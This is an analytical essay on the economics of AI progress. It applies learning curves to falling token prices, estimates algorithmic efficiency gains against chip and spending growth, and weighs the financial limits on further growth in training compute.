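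When Novikov remarks that engineers use Wright's curve with tokens in place of aircraft, he means the text a model learns from in training, not the text it later writes for customers. With the published exponents he cites, the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.17, so doubling a run's compute removes about 11% of it. The learning rate for solar panels is roughly twice as high, but it measures how much cheaper a panel gets when the industry's cumulative output doubles. The 11% measures how much better a model gets when its developer doubles the compute for a run, which costs about twice as much at the same chip prices.

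Novikov also distinguishes learning curves plotted against the number of examples, the number of training steps and the compute budget. He warns that calling a curve exponential or a power law is meaningless unless the horizontal axis is specified.

Some forecasters instead think that chips and AI capability improve for different reasons. Chips follow an industrial learning curve, in which efficiency rises with the number of units made, and the cost of a token may fall in a similar way as companies serve more of them. A model's time horizon follows scaling laws, because it depends on the effective compute used to train the model. This view better matches how models improve. Serving more tokens with fixed weights doesn't change a model's time horizon, but a larger training run can produce a model with a longer one, even if no customer uses it.

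Research can improve models without serving them more or using more compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model trained with the same amount of compute. The newer model scores substantially higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A scaling law with fixed constants would predict equal performance, so the difference must come from better methods or data. Epoch AI thinks better data probably accounts for most gains of this kind, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it.

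### How fast prices have fallen

Serving is the only one of the three processes with a price record to which an analyst could fit Wright's law. Epoch AI studied six benchmarks over three years and found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other performance levels, the price fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, so Epoch AI was less sure that they would last.

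These figures use the price per token, so they miss the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by their price at the time. They then estimated the yearly change in cost at a given score, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. The estimate for software engineering is much less certain because it uses only 21 prices, compared with 138 prices covering 93 models for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

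Price declines varied widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while the price of one in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Although a given level of performance became cheaper, the cost of running the leading models rose between three- and 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

Du's list prices from 2020 to 2026 show a similar divide. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, while flagship prices followed no clear exponential trend. These rates are hard to interpret, though, because Du sorts models into tiers by price. If a model's price falls far enough, the model moves to a lower tier, and the decline no longer counts toward its original tier's rate.

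Price cuts continued in 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna that summer from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) relays OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Both are fivefold savings, but the second required a new model, so it reflects research and training as well as any savings in running the model.

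Prices include profit margins, so a company's own costs would be better evidence. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai reported that Google cut the unit cost of serving its Gemini models by 78% over 2025, or about 4.5-fold. He credited model optimisation, greater efficiency and fuller use of the hardware. This is the nearest public figure to the unit cost in Wright's law, although Pichai didn't define the unit.

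### What developers learn from use

A company that serves billions of requests has many chances to find savings, because its engineers can see where chips sit idle, which requests share computation and how much precision the calculations need. Other savings from volume are economies of scale, as in Goddard's formula, where cost depends on current output. For example, a chip that has loaded part of a model's weights from memory can apply them to many customers' requests at once, so each request costs less when the service is busy. This saving would disappear if the customers left, but the engineers would keep what they had learned.

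Use can also improve the next model. Pichai said that Google's developers were processing half a trillion tokens a day with its internal AI tools in March 2026 and more than three trillion by May, and that this created a "powerful feedback loop" for improving Gemini 3.5. He did not estimate how much the model improved. Three trillion tokens a day is about 90 trillion a month, or about 3% of Google's total in May. If AI companies learn more per token from programmers' corrections than from routine search summaries, total tokens served is a poor measure of experience, even if use does improve models.

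Production could also improve AI through repeated training, because a developer can use one model's output to train the next. In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute used to train BERT. But the gain depends on how good the teacher model is and how much suitable training text it produces, and neither depends directly on how many tokens the company has sold.

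### A worked example

In Wright's law, b is the logarithm of the factor by which price falls divided by the logarithm of the factor by which cumulative output grows. If the price of a fixed ability falls tenfold in a year while cumulative tokens grow tenfold, b = ln 10/ln 10 = 1, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−1), or 50%. If cumulative tokens grow a hundredfold instead, b = ln 10/ln 100 = 0.5, and the learning rate is 29%.

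Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which reflect progress in the chip industry. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this part at about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing ten by 1.3 leaves a 7.7-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues also restrict their analysis to open-weight models, which any company can download and serve, so competition should keep profit margins thin. After adjusting for chips, they find a yearly fall of about threefold.

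| Fall in price over the year | Learning rate if tokens grow tenfold | Learning rate if tokens grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, all causes | 50% | 29% |
| 7.7-fold, without cheaper chips | 46% | 26% |
| Threefold, for open models without cheaper chips | 28% | 15% |

The same market can thus yield a learning rate of 50% or 15%. The threefold figure is also uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives 3.22-fold for GPQA Diamond, with a 90% range from 1.54 to 6.75. If tokens grow tenfold, that range implies a learning rate between 12% and 44%. The choice of quality level matters as much. Under the same assumption, and with the contribution of chips included, Gundlach and colleagues' lowest band gives 15% and their highest gives 64%.

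Google's figures allow a rough estimate of the learning rate. If its monthly token volume grew smoothly between the totals it has announced, and at a similar pace before them, its cumulative tokens rose about 25- to 30-fold during 2025. Combined with the 78% fall in unit cost, that gives b of about 0.46 and a learning rate of about 27%. This is close to the 23% for solar panels, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the estimate covers only one year, the unit is undefined and the quality of tokens changed.

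### Why the fit can't show the cause

Even a perfect fit to Wright's law would not show what made prices fall. When token volume grows and prices fall at steady rates, Wright's law and a simple yearly decline describe the data equally well, as they do for solar panels. Falling prices can also cause usage to grow. Suppose research alone cut the price tenfold, and customers responded by using enough AI to raise cumulative tokens tenfold. The calculation would give a learning rate of 50%, even though serving those tokens had done nothing to lower the price.

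Expected sales can have the same effect on cost as past sales. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, or distil a large one, to make each answer cheaper to produce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in serving compute takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. The extra training is worthwhile only if the developer expects to serve many tokens. Expected volume would then lower the serving cost, but through advance investment rather than accumulated experience, and part of the cost would have moved to training.

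Competition lowers prices too. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14 per million tokens. Early in 2025 DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. This conclusion assumes that DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss.

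DeepSeek is also hard to explain if companies learn mainly from their own production, because it had served far fewer tokens than OpenAI when it undercut OpenAI's prices. Wright's law could still hold if experience spreads between companies through published methods, staff who change jobs and distillation, since the relevant measure would then be the industry's total production. That is plausible, and analysts of solar panels also use industry totals. But it makes the claim harder to test, because there is only one industry total and it rises along with other possible causes of improvement.

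The venture capital firm a16z raised a related difficulty in 2024. It argued that prices in the personal computer era fell largely because chips improved regularly, whereas the cost of serving AI falls for several independent reasons. One is that engineers store a model's weights with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four halves the storage twice, and only two more halvings would leave a single bit. A learning rate fitted to years when engineers made this change includes a saving they can't keep repeating.

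### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct evidence would be a company's own cost per task at a fixed quality, alongside its tokens served, chip generation and hardware utilisation. A change in how fast token volume grows would then help to separate the explanations. Google's token growth has already slowed, from about 50-fold in the year to May 2025 to about sevenfold in the next. For the narrower category of tokens that customers process through Google's programming interface, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports nearly 32 billion a minute in October 2026, up from 7 billion about a year earlier.

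Suppose Google's cumulative tokens grew fivefold in 2026. With b at 0.46, Wright's law would predict that unit cost fell by about 52%, while a steady yearly decline would mean another 78% fall. One year's result wouldn't prove either explanation, because Google also changes its chips and models, but several such years across several companies would be informative.

Open-weight models offer a cleaner comparison, because many companies serve the same weights. If the companies with the largest volumes cut their costs fastest, even after adjusting for chips and current scale, that would suggest learning from production. If costs fell equally fast at large and small providers, shared methods or cheaper hardware would be the more likely cause. Sudden changes in demand unrelated to price, such as a large government contract, would also help separate these causes, as military orders did for wartime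 factories.

To test whether a model learns from user data, a developer could train two versions with equal compute, one with data from use and one without, and compare them on new tasks. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measures how well AI agents learn from experience in chess, Go and Hex. The agents play training games, reflect on them and write an updated version of themselves, which then plays separate test games. The analysis plots the score against the tokens and dollars that learning required, excluding the test games. A developer that kept similar records for its products could tell which use improved a model and which only added to total use.

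## Can the gains from chips, spending and algorithms be separated?

Serving more tokens doesn't give a model new abilities, so forecasters who want to date new abilities look at what goes into training. They usually multiply the inputs together:

E = A·F = A·P·D

Here E is effective compute, A is the gain from algorithmic progress and F is training compute, which equals price-performance (P) times the money spent on computing for the run (D). Each input's share of the growth is then the logarithm of its yearly growth factor divided by the logarithm of the total yearly growth factor.

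If training compute grows fivefold a year and chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold, spending per run must grow about 3.4-fold. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, then on a log scale chips account for 15% of the combined gain, spending for 45% and algorithms for 41% (rounded).

The gains from chips and spending are fairly easy to separate because chips have prices and known speeds, although longer training runs and fuller use of the hardware complicate the split. Algorithmic efficiency, A, can't be measured as directly, so analysts infer it from the performance of models. They nearly always assume that a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, so a method that halves it in a small experiment would also halve it in the largest training run.

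### Parallel shifts and steeper slopes

Anson Ho, who has led several studies of algorithmic progress, explains the assumption in his 2026 review for Epoch AI with a graph in which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. A better method moves the line to the left, because a developer needs less compute to reach the same capability. If the old and new lines are parallel, the method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of capability. If the new line is steeper, that factor grows with compute.

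In the invented example below, the old method gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10^20 FLOP. Method B scores five points higher than the old method at every scale, while method C gains 12 points per tenfold increase.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old score | B's score | B's saving | C's score | C's saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0 | 5 | 3.2-fold | 0 | None |
| 10^22 | 20 | 25 | 3.2-fold | 24 | 2.5-fold |
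| 10^24 | 40 | 45 | 3.2-fold | 48 | 6.3-fold |
| 10^26 | 60 | 65 | 3.2-fold | 72 | 16-fold |

A developer who adopted method C at 10^22 FLOP and then only bought more chips would see the method's compute saving rise from 2.5-fold to 16-fold. An analyst who assumed parallel lines would wrongly attribute the increase to new inventions.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up figures to show how a company could measure the difference. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3. The company then trains a small model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. Matching it with the 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new methods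 cut the compute needed for this model by a factor of 2.5.

The company's effective compute grows tenfold over the year. More compute accounts for a factor of 3, and better methods, measured at the old scale, account for a factor of 2.5. Multiplied together, these give 7.5. The remaining factor of about 1.3 appears only when the company uses the new methods at the larger scale, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Davidson expects this distortion to be small inside companies, because he thinks they compare their methods every few months. It can be much larger for outsiders who compare models many years apart.

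### Estimates from published models

Hernandez and Brown (2020) held accuracy fixed at the level of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and compared how many operations later networks needed to reach it. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold, or about 1.7-fold a year.

No single performance target for language models has been in use for that long, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* fits a statistical model to hundreds of systems from 2012 to 2023. Its central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, but with updated data the 95% range is 1.5 to 64. The estimate covers only pretraining.

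In their 2025 work on the ECI, Ho and colleagues combined the capability trend with each model's training compute and estimated how much each had contributed. They concluded that developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability, with a 95% range of two- to 50-fold across different families of models. An ordinary regression gave 20-fold a year, and direct comparisons of individual models gave about tenfold.

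A simpler method is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line to their compute over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, applies this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell 16- to 60-fold per year, including gains from training after pretraining.

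A LessWrong reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that its high estimate depended on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would partly explain why later models could match them with much less. The reader expected the estimate to fall to around the earlier figures without these two models. The high estimate may still be right about how soon a competitor can match a given model, but it is a poor guide to how fast the best methods improve. Reasoning models complicate both questions because they use extra compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

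Trends fitted to only a few points can also give absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed for a given performance kept falling fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Ho's review for Epoch AI found estimates that, with their error ranges, run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own guess, which includes all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. He trusts the broad conclusion of "several times per year" more than any one number, because different methods and individual cases support it. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, for instance, implies two- to fivefold a year. Early reasoning models brought gains worth about ten times the compute on some benchmarks, but public data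 on compute after pretraining are too scarce to show a trend for that stage.

The range is wide enough to change which input looks most important. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the share of the gains that comes from algorithms is as follows.

| Assumed yearly saving | Algorithms' share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 6% |
| 3-fold | 41% |
| 6-fold | 53% |
| 10-fold | 59% |
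| 60-fold | 72% |
| 300-fold | 78% |

*My picture of the present in AI* informally estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress, with spending on data counted separately. Forecast dates are sensitive to this number, and too low a value may have made the median date in "Bio Anchors" more than a decade too late.

### When developers differ in efficiency

To estimate A, a statistician first has to know how much compute improves a model when methods stay the same. Statisticians can't learn this from the leading models alone, because their compute and methods improve together, just as time and cumulative production rise together in most industries. So they also compare models from the same date that used different amounts of compute. This works if all developers have equally good methods at a given time. Ho's 2024 study assumed that they do, but Parker Whitfill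 pointed out that some developers have better methods than others.

Suppose, for example, that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms, and that a developer with ten times as much compute as its rival also has methods twice as good. Its effective advantage is 20-fold. A statistician who credits all of that advantage to compute will overestimate the value of compute and conclude that algorithms contribute only 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. If the larger developer's methods are half as good as its rival's, the same error raises the estimate for algorithms to 9.6-fold.

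Ho accepts the criticism in his review for Epoch AI. He says the bias could go in either direction, that growth could be as much as nine times slower than his 2024 estimate, and that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

### The experiments with old and new designs

Researchers can avoid the problem by running experiments that set both the method and the compute. Hans Gundlach and his coauthors did this for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones, one at a time, to measure how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

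Most components made little difference to efficiency. A newer activation function, the rule for how each unit responds to its inputs, improved it by 17%. A newer way of representing word order improved it by 44%, and changes to the schedule that sets the size of each training step improved it by less than 5%. The largest gains were a little under twofold.

The gains also overlapped. The savings from four changes, measured separately, multiplied to 3.43-fold, but the combined saving, measured by undoing all four together, was only 1.33-fold. The paper compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore overstate progress even when all the experiments are the same size.

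The team then trained modern Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. At about 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. At about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it was 26 times as efficient. The fitted scaling laws for the removable part of the loss were

Transformer: 86.2·F^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7·F^(−0.067)

Setting these equal shows that an LSTM needs compute proportional to F^(0.093/0.067), or F^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute F. The saving is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, so it grows as F^0.39. Every tenfold increase in F multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

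The paper extends these curves to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, its figure for notable models in 2025, though the largest runs were already far bigger. That is 8.3 tenfold steps above 10^15 FLOP, and over that range the saving grows from a factor of 6.3 to about 10,000. The paper then doubles the saving, based on other studies, to account for mixture-of-experts designs, which run only part of the network for each token. This brings the total to 21,400.

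Two changes account for 91% of this total on a logarithmic scale. The move from the LSTM to the early Transformer contributed a factor of 846, and a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data contributed a factor of nearly ten. Developers had followed a 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that favoured larger models, until the 2022 Chinchilla paper showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the correction as fixing one mistake. All the other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.5.

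In its main estimate, Gundlach's team puts the gain from algorithms between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts it at 22,000-fold. The remaining factor of about three might come from data, better tokenizers or many small inventions. The two studies disagree more about the cause of the gain than about its size. If Gundlach's team is right, much of the measured progress came from using a few inventions at increasing scale, and developers of small models gained far less from it.

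The estimated rate also depends on the baseline used for comparison. The paper considers a series of identical mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twofold relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict rapid progress over 2012 methods even if nobody was improving on today's.

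These conclusions depend heavily on extrapolation. The paper extends its Transformer results to a scale five orders of magnitude above its largest runs, which used about 10^18 FLOP. The LSTM runs all used less than 10^17. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts from a lower 2023 total of 3,360-fold. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, gave totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

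The Transformer's scaling exponent agrees well with those in other studies, but researchers have published little on how LSTMs scale. Better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. The experiments are good evidence that savings can grow with scale, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of total savings.

### Better data as an explanation

If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, it would have risen roughly a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. He finds it hard to explain such a gain by changes in design, since the two models aren't that different. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most gains come from data. Developers once trained on barely filtered web pages, but they now filter heavily and add text written by other models to teach specific skills. One supplier of training data, Surge AI, had revenue of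 more than $1 billion.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* tests this directly. Its experiments cross model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same period, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Because loss isn't comparable between datasets, it scores the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while moving from the design of GPT-2 to that of OLMo-2, an open model, cut it by a factor of 3.7.

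Those factors multiply to 44, but the measured gain from changing both data and design was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. The study found little interaction between the two in the benchmark scores, yet their savings in compute clearly don't multiply. Giving data three times the credit of design therefore compares the results of two separate experiments and doesn't divide up the joint gain.

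The result may also not hold for large models. Filtering out poor text helps a small model a lot because it has little room for what it learns, but a large model can use lower-quality text and may do worse if strict filtering forces it to train on the same pages repeatedly. Many design improvements also prevented large runs from failing, a benefit that doesn't appear in small experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that in a larger comparison, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. The best new dataset, however, was claimed to give a tenfold gain.

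Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this, but a steeper scaling curve can't, because a method that works better at larger scale brings no new gain to a developer that stays at the same scale. If the data comes from another model, some of the apparent saving in compute arises because analysts usually count the new model's compute but not that of the model that produced the data.

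### What Anthropic disclosed about its training compute

All estimates based on published models require training compute figures, which developers usually keep secret. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

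Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an earlier finding that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on later training of a smaller model. When compute falls like this, the standard formula attributes more than the whole gain to algorithms. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who says that greater compute efficiency appears to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research and development.

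According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, although it can't see their figures. If so, Whitfill's objection applies to one of the leading developers, to an extent that outsiders don't know.

A reply to backslashN by the forecaster Vladimir Nesov shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. Training compute is roughly six times the parameters used per token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters per token and 120 training tokens per those parameters, which gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he changed these to 450 billion and 60, which gives 7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter as much. He also had to assume that Anthropic uses its chips less fully, to keep his model consistent with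 plausible profit margins. He notes that "most" still allows the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

Errors like this directly change the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose two years of capability gains correspond to a 225-fold increase in effective compute. If analysts think training compute grew 25-fold, they attribute the remaining ninefold increase to algorithms, or threefold a year. If the newest model actually used a quarter of the compute they assumed, training compute grew only 6.25-fold and algorithms improved 36-fold, or sixfold a year. The estimated share of progress due to algorithms rises from 41% to 66%, even though the models' capabilities are the same.

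If the estimates for every model were off by the same factor, the growth rates would not change. Errors that change over time or differ between developers do distort the rates, and both kinds are likely now that companies are more secretive and train their models in more varied ways. A catch-up estimate exaggerates progress if the figure for the earlier model is too high, and understates it if the figure for the later model is too high.

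Even a correct split wouldn't show what caused the progress. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of this spending goes to serving customers, but some pays for researchers' experiments to find and test better methods. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs and fail in large ones, so some of these experiments have to be large. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers therefore buy part of their algorithmic progress with chips and money, although it is a separate input in the formula.

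### Forecasting the total without its parts

Defenders of trend forecasting can reasonably reply that they may not need to separate the inputs. If compute and algorithms both improve at steady rates, capability depends on the sum of their logarithmic growth rates, so an analyst who divides that sum wrongly between them will still forecast the total correctly. Similarly, an investor in solar panels could rely on falling prices without knowing whether research or production caused them.

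The ECI allows a rough test. Epoch AI gives a score of 136.6 for o1-mini, the first reasoning model in its trend of 14 points a year. Extending the trend from that score gives about 167 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, confirm that this was above the trend before GPT-6 Astra. The forecast was too low by about half a year of progress, a small error compared with the differences between estimates of algorithmic progress, which vary by a factor of hundreds.

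Separating the gains matters again if one input starts growing at a different rate. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, and that half of this gain, in logarithms, comes from using existing methods at larger scale. If growth in training compute then slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the algorithmic gain also falls, to about 2.4-fold, and effective compute grows 5.9-fold a year. A forecaster who treated the two inputs as independent would expect 7.5-fold growth. After five years, that forecaster would overestimate effective compute by a factor of more than three, even though both accounts fitted the earlier trend equally well.

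## Is the growth of AI computing power a regularity of technology or a spending decision?

Whether training compute can keep growing fivefold a year depends on what has made it grow. A developer can get more computation into a training run by buying chips with better price-performance, running them for longer or using more of them at once. Better price-performance provides more computation for the same money, but at fixed chip prices, doubling the length of a run or the number of chips roughly doubles its cost.

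### The sources of growth

Training compute is the product of three quantities:

F = P·K·T

Here P is price-performance (operations per second per dollar of chips), K is the value of the chips used for the run, and T is the length of the run. K·T is proportional to the cost of the run.

Epoch AI estimates that F has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and P 1.49-fold a year since 2023. It also finds, from data on 38 leading language models, that training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. Dividing five by 1.49 and 1.4 gives 2.4-fold yearly growth in K.

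| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Share of growth (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More chips at once, by value | 2.4 | 54% |

Longer runs and more chips both cost money, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Together they would raise the cost of a run 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 3.5-fold.

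Epoch AI's breakdown, which starts in 2018, uses physical quantities instead of dollars. Each year, chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. Faster chips again account for only about a quarter of the total growth, even though the whole gain in speed is attributed to technology under this method, including when the faster chips cost more.

If spending per run stopped rising, training compute would grow only 1.49-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years instead of every five months. After five years it would be about seven times as large instead of 3,100 times. The remaining growth is uneven, since price-performance barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Developers who rent their chips also depend on rental prices per chip-hour, which rose by about 30% in early 2026.

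AI could still improve on a flat budget. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This calculation assumes algorithms would improve as fast on a flat budget as they did before.

### Why training runs can't keep getting longer

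Run length will probably stop contributing soon. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a fixed date. Starting earlier allows a longer run but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of the run is proportional to

T·exp(−gT)

which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses yearly gains of 1.35-fold from hardware and threefold from algorithms, so g = ln(1.35 × 3) = 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the best length is less than five months.

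Once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year if the other two sources of growth continue at the same pace. To maintain fivefold annual growth, developers would have to increase the value of the chips in each run 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

### Budgets and the size of the economy

Critics of compute extrapolation argue that growth bought with rising budgets must slow when those budgets become large relative to the economy. Transistor counts could grow without rising budgets because engineers knew how to fit more transistors on a chip without raising its price. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit in the space of one. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers also lowered the voltage in proportion, the smaller transistors would switch faster and the chip would not run hotter. Engineers followed this method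 for about three decades. Shrinking was limited by physics and engineering rather than by budgets, and each improvement gave customers more reason to buy the next chip.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP. Capital spending at five large cloud companies has grown about 70% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. To show how soon AI budgets could become a problem, the table extends that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, assuming world output starts at $100 trillion and grows 5% a year in current prices.

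| Year | AI capital spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 1.0% |
| 2027 | $1.7 trillion | 1.6% |
| 2028 | $2.9 trillion | 2.6% |
| 2029 | $4.9 trillion | 4.2% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 6.9% |
| 2031 | $14.2 trillion | 11.1% |

Spending passes 10% of world output in 2031. All investment, including housing, roads and factories, takes about a quarter of world output today, so AI would need more than two fifths of that. Even if world output grew 10% a year, spending would reach 10% of it only about six months later. For comparison, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts US growth at an annual rate of 4.3% after inflation, up from 2.2% the quarter before.

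Even if spending grows 70% a year, training compute can't keep growing fivefold a year for long. With that spending growth and the gain in price-performance, new computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the same as Epoch AI's figure for chip sales. For new computing power worldwide to grow fourfold a year, capital spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

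### How much room developers have left

Leading developers can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. In an Epoch AI scenario, these two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years.

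Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Developers can also move compute from other uses into training, so one very large run could stay on trend even after growth in the company's total compute has slowed.

The companies that build most of the data centres haven't slowed down. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports up to $828 billion of planned capital spending in 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Without SpaceX, the companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Fitzgerald expects them to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027.

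Cloud companies' operating cash flow hasn't kept up with their capital spending. In June, Epoch AI estimated that operating cash flow at five of these companies was growing 23% a year, a third as fast as their capital spending, and that spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had more capital spending than operating cash flow. Alphabet did so two quarters earlier than its own trend had implied, partly because of a European fine, and Meta four quarters earlier. If the same growth rates continued after spending equalled cash flow, the five companies would need outside money for 28% of their capital spending one year later and 48% two years later.

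Much of this money will be borrowed, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that the financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In the Bank's view, this makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports estimates that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank also thinks this borrowing may be pushing up interest rates worldwide. If so, the build-out is raising its own borrowing costs, which a falling price per chip doesn't reflect.

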